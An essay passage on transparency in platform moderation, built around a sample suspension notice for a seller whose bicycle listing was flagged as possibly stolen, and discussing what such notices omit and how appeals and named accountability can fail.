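> We have suspended your account because we think the bicycle you listed on 3 March may be stolen. Our software found a possible but weak match with a theft report. A reviewer then compared two photographs and decided to suspend your account. The reviewer works for a contractor, has two days' training in checking listings, and could have dismissed the match. The reviewer did not contact you or see any proof of purchase. If the bicycle is yours, you can reply with a receipt, the frame number or an older photograph. A different reviewer, who can restore your account, will review your evidence and send you a decision with reasons within five working days. You can also ask to speak to that reviewer by phone. Your case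 number is 48213. Helen Price, our director of seller accounts, is responsible for how we review listings. If you disagree with the second decision, you can complain to the ombudsman at the address below.

The new notice separates what the software did from what the person did, something European platforms are already partly required to do. Disclosing that the person had two days' training may embarrass the marketplace into providing more.

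The notice omits the reviewer's name and code, the match score, and the details that looked similar. It also omits the forty seconds, which would strengthen the seller's complaint but not help her prove she owns the bicycle. The auditor needs that figure for every case, and the public should see the average.

A thief who receives this email learns that the marketplace compares photographs with theft reports, but most thieves could guess that. If the marketplace has strong evidence of organised theft, or the police ask it not to warn a suspect, it could send a shorter notice and record why. An auditor should check how often this happens, because otherwise the shorter notice could become routine.

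### How disclosure can fail

The name a company prints on a notice may not identify anyone responsible. Customer-service staff often sign messages with invented first names, and "Helen Price" could be a real director who has no say over the quota or the budget. A regulator can test her authority by asking for an example of a decision she made about either one. If every change needed someone else's approval, the notice named the wrong person.

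The second reviewer may not have real power to restore the account. Suppose the marketplace reports 2,000 appeals and only three reversals. The first decisions might be excellent, and an auditor could test this by mixing in invented appeals with conclusive receipts. If those fail too, the second reviewers either can't overturn a suspension or aren't reading the evidence. An appeals process like this may do more harm than having none, because an honest seller could spend weeks on an appeal before looking for help elsewhere.

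A forum may also receive good information but have little power to act on it. In the European Union, users can take disputes with online platforms to certified independent bodies, but those bodies cannot impose a binding solution. One of them might read the seller's receipt, see that the reviewer never asked for it, and conclude that the suspension was wrong, but the marketplace could still refuse to reopen her account. The body could publish how often each platform ignores its decisions, which would give regulators and journalists something to investigate. The seller might still have to go to court to get her account back.
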